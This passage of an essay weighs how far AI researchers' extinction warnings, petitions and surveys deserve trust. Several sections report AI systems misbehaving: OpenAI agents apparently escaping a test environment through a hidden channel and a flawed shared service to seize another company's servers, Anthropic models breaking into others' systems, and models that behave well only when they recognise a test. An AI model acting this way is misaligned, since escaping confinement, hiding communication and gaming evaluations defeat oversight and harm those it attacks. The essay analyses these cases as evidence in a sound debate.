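where each *p* is the probability of one step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Imagine two researchers who agree completely about the technology. Both give 80% to the first step and 50% to the second. One is pessimistic about security, human response and politics, and gives each of them 80%. Her total is about 20%. The other gives each of them 30% and arrives at about 1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of almost 20, and nothing either of them has learned about machine learning explains the difference.

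Many alarmed researchers would reply that the last three steps are not really separate, because an AI far more intelligent than any human would find a way past every defence, whatever generals and diplomats did. The last three probabilities would then be close to 100%, the total would be close to 40%, and the people who understand the first two steps would understand most of what matters. But training models does not teach anyone how much intelligence can achieve against locked doors, slow laboratory work and armed opponents, so the claim needs support from people who know about those obstacles. The formula also covers only one route to extinction. Others, such as a war that people fight with AI weapons, would add to the total, and they depend even more on politics.

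Collins and Evans call subjects of this kind reflexive historical sciences. Researchers in these subjects study a single course of events that they cannot repeat in a laboratory, and the outcome depends partly on what people decide to do about it. Collins and Evans use global warming as their example. They conclude that such a subject needs experts on politics and policy among its technical advisers, in addition to the ordinary political debate about what to do.

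A researcher can say something useful about extinction without being an expert on all five steps. Ballantyne allows experts to make conditional claims, which state what follows if people in another field are right about something. An alignment researcher might say, "If security specialists cannot reliably contain a system this capable, we have no way to ensure it would be safe outside containment." This is less dramatic than a percentage, but the audience would know which part of the argument depends on her expertise and whom to ask about the rest.

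Courts may need a stricter rule. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that expert witnesses must stay within their field, and that saying they are no longer speaking as experts is not enough. Judges can often tell from a witness's credentials and record when testimony falls outside that field, and should then exclude it, but no one screens claims this way for readers of X.

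### Which judgments improve with experience

Even within a single field, people can practise for decades without becoming good at a particular kind of judgment. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying the mistakes people make when they trust their intuition. Gary Klein studied professionals with excellent intuition, such as fire commanders who can sense that a building is about to collapse. They worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, but their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports that they mostly agreed.

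Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people can develop skilled intuition only if their environment contains reliable clues about what will happen next and they have the chance to learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not explain how.

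Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible, since large historical developments may depend on tiny accidents. They ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female.

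A person may be skilled at one task and have no skill at another that looks similar. Auditors, for instance, are good at checking accounts receivable but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal. It encourages overconfidence, because people with excellent judgment on familiar tasks cannot easily tell when they have reached the limits of their skill. An expert's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the expert is right.

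The four kinds of risk claim differ greatly in how well they meet this standard. Researchers who report incidents have often watched many models in many tests. When they think they know how a model got out of a test environment, they can check by fixing the fault and running the test again. They get less clear feedback on why the model behaved as it did, which may be partly why Anthropic changed its explanation of the break-ins by its own models.

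AI researchers have expertise on some claims about mechanisms and trends but not others. Someone in Coxon's former job finds out fairly quickly whether a change in training has made a model better, and after three years should have a good sense of what works. But nobody has practiced controlling a superintelligence. Some of the feedback researchers get could also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He infected them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he learned nothing from seeing his predictions come true. Similarly, developers could get years of reassuring results from a model that behaved well only when it recognized a test.

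Estimating the probability of extinction meets neither condition. The outcome depends on long-term politics, and no researcher has made a hundred such estimates and seen how they turned out. This is as much a problem for a researcher who is sure the probability is close to zero as it is for Hubinger. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so a careful explicit calculation might do better, but it would still need numbers for the five steps, and most of those would come from somebody's intuition.

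AI researchers also get little feedback on their policy recommendations. The effects of a law or treaty take years to appear and are hard to separate from the effects of other events. Researchers might get useful feedback on some narrow proposals, such as whether giving outside evaluators more access helps them find faults, but they have had none on whether a ban on superintelligence would hold.

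### What AI experts know about AI safety

Many AI researchers have never studied the second step, the AI's goals, though it might seem to belong to their field. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who had at least a year's professional experience in machine learning or graduate training in it. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

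Field asked respondents how well they knew various concepts. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and 63% for instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival, and it is central to most arguments that AI might turn against people. Only 2% were that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The safety researchers knew the safety concepts much better than the others did, but knew slightly less about machine-learning methods.

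The respondents' opinions formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the first tended to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that its operators can always turn it off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. They also tended to want advanced AI sooner. People in the second expected advanced AI to develop drives for control and self-preservation and thought that researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters overlapped a good deal. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so some people must have agreed with both statements.

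Respondents who knew less about safety research were less worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

Field's data fit another explanation equally well. People who already find the danger plausible have a reason to read about it, while those who think it is nonsense do not. Field also had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. That gives his explanation little support, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only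 about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% of respondents did not really know the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI.

The sample also has weaknesses. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Only about ten of the participants were safety researchers, and he recruited most of them through a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study. The exact percentages could easily be wrong for the whole field.

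Still, the survey is a good reason to be careful with the phrase "the experts say". A report that AI experts are worried, or that they are not, may rest largely on the opinions of people who are excellent at building models but have barely encountered the arguments about what goals those models might have. Asking only safety researchers avoids this problem but creates another, because few people choose that career unless they already think the danger is serious.

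### Does working in the industry make people less reliable?

According to the subheading of Ball's September column, working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more", and most of their predictions have been wrong. He complains that Coxon and Hubinger's public statements didn't draw on their special knowledge, though he doesn't think they are lying. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, which had been in the news for weeks. Ball writes that he could have made up the same story himself. He also thinks Hubinger's 10% seems "plucked out of thin air".

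In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, a longer essay published the following month, Ball suggests how the industry might distort its members' judgment. He argues that the companies have long cultivated a myth of brilliant men creating technologies beyond ordinary understanding, and that they now seem to believe it themselves. People convinced of their own genius will naturally think whatever they make must be enormously powerful, for good or ill. The same error could produce both Coxon's fear and the prediction by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. Ball says that prediction bewilders people who develop drugs.

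This is a plausible account of how skilled people become overconfident, and it fits what Kahneman and Klein say about fractionated expertise. But it doesn't show that insiders are less reliable than everyone else, which would require comparing their forecasts with those of outsiders on the same questions. Ball's examples support the weaker conclusion that working at an AI company adds little to people's authority when they repeat a public story or offer a number without explaining it. This conclusion doesn't apply to first-hand reports from inside the companies, and it doesn't mean that the public story is false.

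### The July attack as a familiar security problem

Dramatic events can mislead people who do not know how to interpret them. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask built to carry nuclear waste. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that this should convince anyone. Other experts noticed that the organizers had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon, and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact that could have pierced the flask. Later that year, American officials crashed an airliner carrying a new fuel meant to make fires less likely. The plane burned spectacularly, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. But the crash had been more violent than planned, much of the fuel had not burned, and specialists thought some passengers could have escaped. Collins and Evans say that in both cases the public lacked the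 expertise to judge what it had seen.

The attack on Hugging Face was a similar spectacle. OpenAI's agents, which were meant to be confined to a test environment, set up a hidden way to communicate, found an unknown flaw in a shared service, reached the internet and took control of another company's servers. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, gives a security engineer's interpretation of the attack as a serious operational failure and no great revelation about what AI can do. OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another but let all of them reach a shared component that had network access. Security engineers have known for over 30 years that confined programs sometimes get out, and web browser designers assume this will happen and add further layers of defence. Horatau says OpenAI did not do this. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell agrees that the company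 lacked proper security. According to Ball, she notes that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, and that its staff could have shut the agents down at any time if they had been paying attention.

Horatau and Mitchell are well placed to say how the agents got out and what would have stopped them. If they are right, this incident is weaker evidence that AI is becoming uncontrollable than Coxon suggested on CNN, since ordinary precautions might have prevented it. But poor security does not explain why the agents pursued the hacking test OpenAI had given them outside its limits, which is the question for alignment researchers. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits also classes the recent cases as security incidents, but he told Hall that alignment looks much harder than his own work, and he declined to predict the future.

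Other people in the same profession find the problem less familiar. Hugging Face said the attack was "different from anything we had handled before" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *This one was different from anything we had handled before*). Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne told Hall that 10,000 agents working together have the power of a collective and will eventually find a way in. Security practices were developed against human attackers, who have to sleep, unlike AI agents. Researchers told Sabin (2026, *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

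### A new hazard with no settled experts

AI researchers can answer much of this criticism by arguing that no other experts know these risks better. Epidemiologists, diplomats and security specialists would all be applying experience of a different hazard. Viruses don't make plans, the missiles that diplomats have negotiated over don't copy themselves, and most of what security specialists know comes from fighting human hackers. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters facing a blaze in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has been unexpectedly damaged. These firefighters are real experts, but they have never had the chance to learn how such a building behaves. AI researchers have at least spent years watching these particular systems, including models that the public has not seen.

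The charge of trespassing also assumes that the subject already belongs to an established group of experts. In reply to Ballantyne, Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises the question of who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Long-established professions can do this for chemistry and medicine, but no such profession exists for extinction by AI, and if everyone without complete expertise stayed silent, nobody would discuss the subject. Governments can't wait for such a profession to develop, either. Collins and Evans point out that politics moves faster than scientific agreement, so politicians constantly have to decide who counts as an expert before the scientists have settled their dispute.

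This is a good reason to listen to AI researchers early and to take what they say about the first two steps very seriously, but it doesn't justify accepting their estimates for the whole chain. Even the people closest to a problem may be guessing when nobody has the experience needed to judge it reliably.

But experts can often tell that something is wrong before they can say what will result. Kahneman and Klein consider the ability to recognize an unfamiliar situation a sign of real expertise. A good physician notices when a patient's symptoms fit no known disease, which is useful to know even if she can't yet say whether the patient will die. When people who have trained many models say that the newest ones behave in ways they did not expect and cannot reliably correct, they are using the same ability.

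Along with his 10% probability estimate, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He would be among the first to know if it had one, and he didn't need a theory of war or diplomacy to say that it didn't. His expertise supports that admission far better than it supports the 10% estimate, which got most of the attention.

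## Agreement among experts: how much do many signatures add?

AI researchers had agreed in public that AI might kill everyone before Hubinger and the colleagues who backed him did. On 30 May 2023 hundreds of people signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DigitalRosh's news summary, also titled *Statement on AI Risk*, reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed. A listener who suspects that one researcher's 10% estimate is partly guesswork may still find it hard to believe that 350 people who know the subject are all mistaken.

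The historian of science Naomi Oreskes thinks agreement can carry an authority that no individual has. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), she argues that there is no single scientific method, and that scientists' claims deserve trust because other scientists try hard to find fault with them, through peer review and in many other ways. Much of science consists of "social practices and procedures of adjudication", she writes in an extract published by Science Friday as *Why Should We Trust Science?*. Even a gifted researcher can't supply this scrutiny alone, because people are bad at spotting the faults in their own work. Consensus in a field is a sign that a claim has survived scrutiny. As a review in Technology and Society points out, Oreskes also requires the process to be open to a diverse community of scientists. On this view, a list of signatures adds authority only to the extent that the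 claim has been through such scrutiny.

### When agreement reflects knowledge

People also agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as a shared bias or a common enemy. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that outsiders may infer knowledge from a consensus only when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He gives three conditions for this, each of which a group can meet more or less fully.

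The members must share standards, so that they mean the same thing by their words and accept the same kinds of evidence. Miller's example of failure is the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where delegations agreed on a text about "reproductive rights" and "family planning" largely because each could interpret the terms differently. The consensus must also draw on varied evidence that seems to support the same conclusion, as when studies of animals and studies of human populations both implicate a chemical. If one method has a hidden flaw, the others probably don't share it.

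Finally, the group must be socially diverse. Miller asks the reader to imagine that several kinds of study all find passive smoking harmless, but that tobacco companies funded them all. The evidence still looks varied, but the companies' money explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

Experts can also agree because unrelated pressures happen to push them the same way. From the mid-1950s, doctors agreed for about thirty years that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist seemed to have refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, the physiology of the time suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from lifelong antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. Barry Marshall eventually infected himself with the bacteria, cured himself, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

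### Counting independent voices

If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru tells them, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. Most experts' judgments are partly independent of one another, and a standard statistical formula shows how much the degree of independence matters.

Suppose *n* people each estimate some quantity. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The error of their average then has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. With *m* fully independent people it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent voices:

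$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.2 between their opinions, 350 signatories count as about five independent ones (350 divided by 70.8). They would count as about 19 if the correlation were 0.05 and about two if it were 0.5.

Adding more people of the same sort hardly helps, because the effective number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between people's errors. At a correlation of 0.2, even 70,000 signatories count as about five independent opinions. Twenty people whose errors correlate at only 0.05 count as about ten, so a small group from different backgrounds can provide more evidence than a very long petition.

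The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. Measuring the real one would require comparing many researchers' estimates with what happened, which nobody can do for extinction. The formula also leaves out the benefits of discussion. Miller points out that scientists who argue with one another and divide up the work usually reach better conclusions than they would alone, although their views become less independent. In the formula's terms, discussion can raise ρ while lowering σ², and the group's estimate may become more accurate overall. That is less likely if the people who would have objected are not part of the discussion.

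Five independent warnings would still be strong evidence. The earlier listener starts at 2% and thinks a researcher is four times as likely to warn of a real danger as of an imaginary one. Five independent warnings multiply her odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and raise her estimate to about 95%. But on the same assumptions, each expert who looked into the matter and saw no cause for warning divides her odds by four, so five of them would bring her back to 2%. A petition lists the people who signed but not how many informed people read it and declined, so she can't work out her odds from the signatures alone.

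### What AI researchers have in common

AI researchers could make the same mistake for several reasons, the most visible being that many share an employer. Of the 50 prominent signatories whom the Center for AI Safety lists with their positions, 20 worked for companies developing AI models, 12 of them for Google or OpenAI. Colleagues see the same internal results and hear the same interpretation of them. Anthropic's change of explanation suggests that its staff may at first have misread why its models broke into other people's systems. If they did, ten of them repeating the first account would not have made it more accurate.

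Most of them also learned the same methods, and they judge progress by many of the same benchmarks, so they could all overlook the same obstacle outside computing, such as how slowly laboratories and factories work. Those who worry most about extinction have often read the same arguments. In February 2026, 59 people at a small meeting of specialists in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) gave a median probability of 25% that humans would go extinct or permanently lose power by 2100. The organizers had chosen people who already worked on such risks, and some participants had read one another's memos before answering.

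Sceptics are no more independent of one another than the people who sign warnings. Many work at the same companies and trained in the same departments, and Field's survey suggests that many have never encountered the safety arguments. A hundred researchers who dismiss the danger for the same untested reason also count as very few independent opinions.

Agreement among rivals is somewhat better evidence than agreement among colleagues. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei compete for customers and staff, and all three signed the 2023 statement on AI risk. They would have noticed different things in different models. But they also share some interests, and Miller's tobacco case shows how much shared interests can matter.

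### What the two statements commit people to

The 2023 sentence contains no probability, date or policy, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it alongside someone who put it at 90%. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, then explained on his blog that he had been thinking about the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not the word "extinction".

The Center for AI Safety kept its statement vague because a longer text would have lost signatures. The Center wanted to show how many serious people took the worst risks seriously, at a time when some experts found it hard to say so. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton and Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, along with the chief executives of three leading laboratories, professors at Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics and nuclear technology.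 It also noted that no leader of Meta had signed. After this, nobody could fairly say that only the fringe of the field worried about extinction by AI.

But a joint statement can hide disagreement. Miller recounts how leading American geneticists drafted a joint report on atomic radiation in 1956 while disagreeing deeply about which doses were safe. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. There is no sign that the signatories of 2023 planned to hide their differences, but the sentence they signed does so anyway, because it fits almost any level of worry.

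The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, asks for much more. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and under control, and once the public strongly supports it. The institute reported almost 65,000 signatures that month. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō.

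Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names supporters as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the actor Stephen Fry. Hardin lists none of the three chief executives from 2023.

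This group is far more diverse than the first, but Miller wants diversity among people who have examined the evidence. Fry's signature shows what Fry wants, but it is little evidence of whether engineers could control a superintelligence. The statement is a recommendation, and diverse signatures support a recommendation better than they support a prediction. A person could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely, because the preamble also lists economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity as concerns.

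The statement also reverses the usual argument about consensus, that scientists agree on the danger, by requiring them to agree on safety before anyone goes ahead. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, told Hardin's organization that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", merely a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement does not specify whose agreement would count or how anyone would establish it. By Miller's standards, a consensus among the developers' own staff would not be enough.

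### What surveys of researchers have found

A survey can reach people who would never sign a petition. The best known is by AI Impacts, a research group that in October 2023 invited everyone it could find who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those whose email addresses worked. The survey asked when AI would gain various abilities, but its most quoted result concerns human extinction.

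Each respondent who got this question saw one of three versions, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but differed in the cause or the period specified.

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
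| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row should look odd, because losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could cause extinction and cannot be more probable than all the ways together. Yet the researchers who saw the narrower question gave a median twice as high, and the 2022 survey found the same gap. Apparently, naming a specific cause makes the disaster easier to imagine. People who quote "10%" and "5%" may be citing differently worded questions from the same survey.

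The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On the first version, the middle 90% of responses ran from 0% to 70%, so the median of 5% doesn't show that many researchers agreed on that figure. But more than half gave at least 5%, so most did not treat the risk as negligible. Most were also hopeful about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at everything, with 68% thinking good outcomes more likely than bad ones. They split almost evenly over pace, with 35% preferring slower progress over the next five years and 38% preferring faster.

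Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents know AI but have no special skill in forecasting. They cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, paid respondents, and found no large bias in who took part. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many were written from the perspective of people who already believed in the danger. If many sceptics also declined, the published figures are too high.

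These results are now dated, because respondents answered three years ago, before AI agents could do a day's skilled work on their own. More recent surveys have asked different questions. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities because doing so treats them as having privileged access to the future. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses. They asked each person, in an open question, to name their single biggest worry. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation.

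O'Donovan and colleagues see this result as a corrective to the focus on extinction, and it shows that the fear Coxon described was not typical of the field in 2024. It does not contradict the AI Impacts result, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about fraud that is happening now. The question also asked for only one worry, so extinction could be the second worry of many researchers without appearing in their answers.

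The figures in a third survey look more alarming than those in the other two, but they are not probabilities of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of them, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe within five years was above 10% if organizations and governments carried on as before. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons, it was 21.5%. The survey counted a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. The definition also included harms such as authoritarian rule and the loss of privacy on a civilizational scale.

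Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. This deliberately makes the final answers less independent, but it also clears up disagreements that come from misunderstanding the question, which a one-off survey cannot do. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to defer to the most famous participant.

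### The same question put to 241 language models

In November 2026 a psychologist gave the first of the three AI Impacts questions, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause was humans losing control of AI. This looks like a strong consensus compared with the researchers' answers, which ranged from 0% to 70%.

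The models' agreement adds almost nothing to the researchers' own estimates. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, including newspaper articles about the AI Impacts survey and probably the survey itself. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Like the guru's followers, the models repeat what they have been taught, but they have many gurus and reproduce something like an average. If the models' errors correlated at 0.9, all 241 would count as 1.1 independent models.

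Kauk does not present the figure as an independent judgment and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. People who ask a chatbot about extinction and hear "about 10%" may take it for a second opinion. If they repeat it in print, developers will train later models on that too.

Simple averaging less easily explains why more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher answers, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Perhaps the stronger models' answers partly reflect what such systems can do. But price is a rough measure of ability, and stronger models may simply have learned from more of the writing of worried experts. As Kauk suggests, a better test would be to train a model without any published estimates and then ask it the question.

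### Panels that have to give their reasons

Surveys and petitions collect experts' conclusions, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), on which governments rely, also requires its authors to write down the evidence. Governments and observer organizations nominate the authors, and an elected bureau of scientists selects them. The authors assess the published research and are instructed to record differing views that have substantial scientific support. They attach a level of confidence to their findings and, where they can, a likelihood on a fixed scale, on which "very likely" means at least 90%. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes the summary cautious and slow to produce, but hard for those governments to disown.

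The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit held by the British government in 2023. Saeri and colleagues cite it as a catalogue of threats ranging from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but the writers have the final say over the text. The report describes disagreements among researchers. On loss of control, it says that some experts find it implausible while others think it likely enough to deserve attention, and it gives no probability of catastrophe.

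That restraint makes the report a better guide to the state of the evidence than either petition. But its chair, Bengio, signed both petitions, so the three documents are not fully independent confirmations.

The United Nations has tried to spread membership more widely. The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February from a list the secretary-general proposed. The United States voted against the appointments. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, which directly reduces one source of correlated error. The panel must assess the evidence every year without prescribing policy, and its mandate does not require it to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

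Neither body could easily produce such a number the way the IPCC produces its likelihoods. Climate scientists can test their models against well over a century of temperature readings. Today, an AI panel that wanted a probability of extinction would have to combine its members' own estimates, and the result would be another small survey.

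## Disinterestedness: does a stake in AI discredit a warning?

"This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote in one of his September posts. He evidently expected readers to ask what he or his former employer stood to gain by frightening them. Readers who can't judge a forecast of extinction can still find out whether the person making it owns shares in an AI company.

A disinterested speaker has no stake in whether people believe a claim, beyond its being true. The sociologist Robert Merton counted disinterestedness among the four norms of science in a 1942 essay, later reprinted as *The Normative Structure of Science*. He attributed the rarity of fraud in science to checking by other experts, who gain by finding mistakes, rather than to unusual selflessness among scientists. He added that a scientist who appeals directly to laypeople escapes much of this control and can more easily abuse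 an expert's authority. Coxon's thread, which had 150 million views, appealed directly to laypeople. If Merton is right, the public has reason to ask who would catch AI researchers if they exaggerated, as well as whether they mean what they say.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

Medicine's standard account of conflicts of interest comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). A professional has a primary interest, such as a patient's health or the validity of a study, and secondary interests, such as income or prestige. A conflict exists when a secondary interest could distort the professional's judgment about the primary one. The US Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) likewise defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence.

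Under both definitions, a conflict of interest is a situation that can exist without any bias. A judge whose brother is on trial has one even if she would have been fair. Thompson defined it this way because outsiders can rarely tell what someone's motives are but can often find out who pays them. He also thought most secondary interests were legitimate, since doctors have to earn a living. Hubinger's employer sold shares to the public ten weeks after he put the chance of extinction above 10%. He therefore has a conflict of interest, and saying so does not accuse him of anything.

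The usual remedy is disclosure, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Advisers paid for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20, or about $24 when they also had to disclose this incentive. Perhaps disclosing the bias made them feel freer to act on it. The people receiving the advice discounted it, but not by enough.

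### What sponsorship does to drug research

Medical researchers have measured the effect of money on findings better than anyone else. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that manufacturers had not sponsored. Sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often and favourable conclusions 34% more often. For example, if half of independent studies reported favourable results, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

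The sponsored studies scored about as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and somewhat better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets the real treatment. But sponsors may influence results through choices those checks do not cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often. A reader who looked only for technical errors would therefore have missed much of the problem.

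The drug figures show that funding affects results, but also that sponsored research is still informative. Regulators approve most new drugs largely on the strength of trials that the manufacturers paid for. But manufacturers have to register many of their trials in advance and give regulators the data, and AI companies mostly face no such constraints when they talk about extinction. The direction of the bias is also obvious in drug research, because no company profits from finding that its drug fails, whereas it is much harder to tell which conclusion about AI is profitable.

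### Industry's share of AI research

Companies now dominate the part of AI research that needs the most computing power. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024.

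Universities still do a great deal of research. In 2020, 38% of papers at the leading AI conferences had at least one industry author, so most had none. But academics often depend on companies too, for computing power, grants or their students' jobs. The Leiden Declaration, which mathematicians issued in 2026, complains that companies have drawn in colleagues with "lucrative jobs, monetary rewards, computing resources" while universities are short of money, as Futurism reported. It also warns of "a strong commercial incentive" for developers to overstate what their products can do, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026).

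If the public listened only to people with no connection to the industry, it would ignore most of those who have trained a large model and many of those who say the danger is small. An AI company's chief scientist has the same kind of stake whether they predict extinction or call it a fantasy.

### Fear as advertising

*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) gives a careful version of the suspicion that Coxon tried to head off. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real but argues that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. AI companies need enormous investment, and investors want to know that they are buying something enormously powerful. If a technology could end civilization, it could presumably also do routine commercial work, such as answering customers'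 emails.

The argument that warnings about a technology can help sell it predates this year's alarm about AI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who argued that a company need not worry about scaring off customers when it sells "fearsome power". It also quotes a parallel from 2019, when critics said Facebook had helped swing elections with targeted messages. Joseph Bernstein pointed out that this claim was excellent publicity for a company that sells targeted messages.

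Others find it absurd to treat warnings about AI as a sales pitch. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a salesman for a microwave oven that cooks perfectly but also paralyses the family and may well kill them. Few people would buy one. But the comparison works only if the buyer and the victim are the same person. An employer may buy a product that terrifies the staff, and an investor may buy shares in the company that makes it.

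Serazio's own research counts somewhat against him here. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The ads offer help with organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter. The companies may save the frightening material for investors, an idea that can be tested against the long document Anthropic had to write for investors this autumn.

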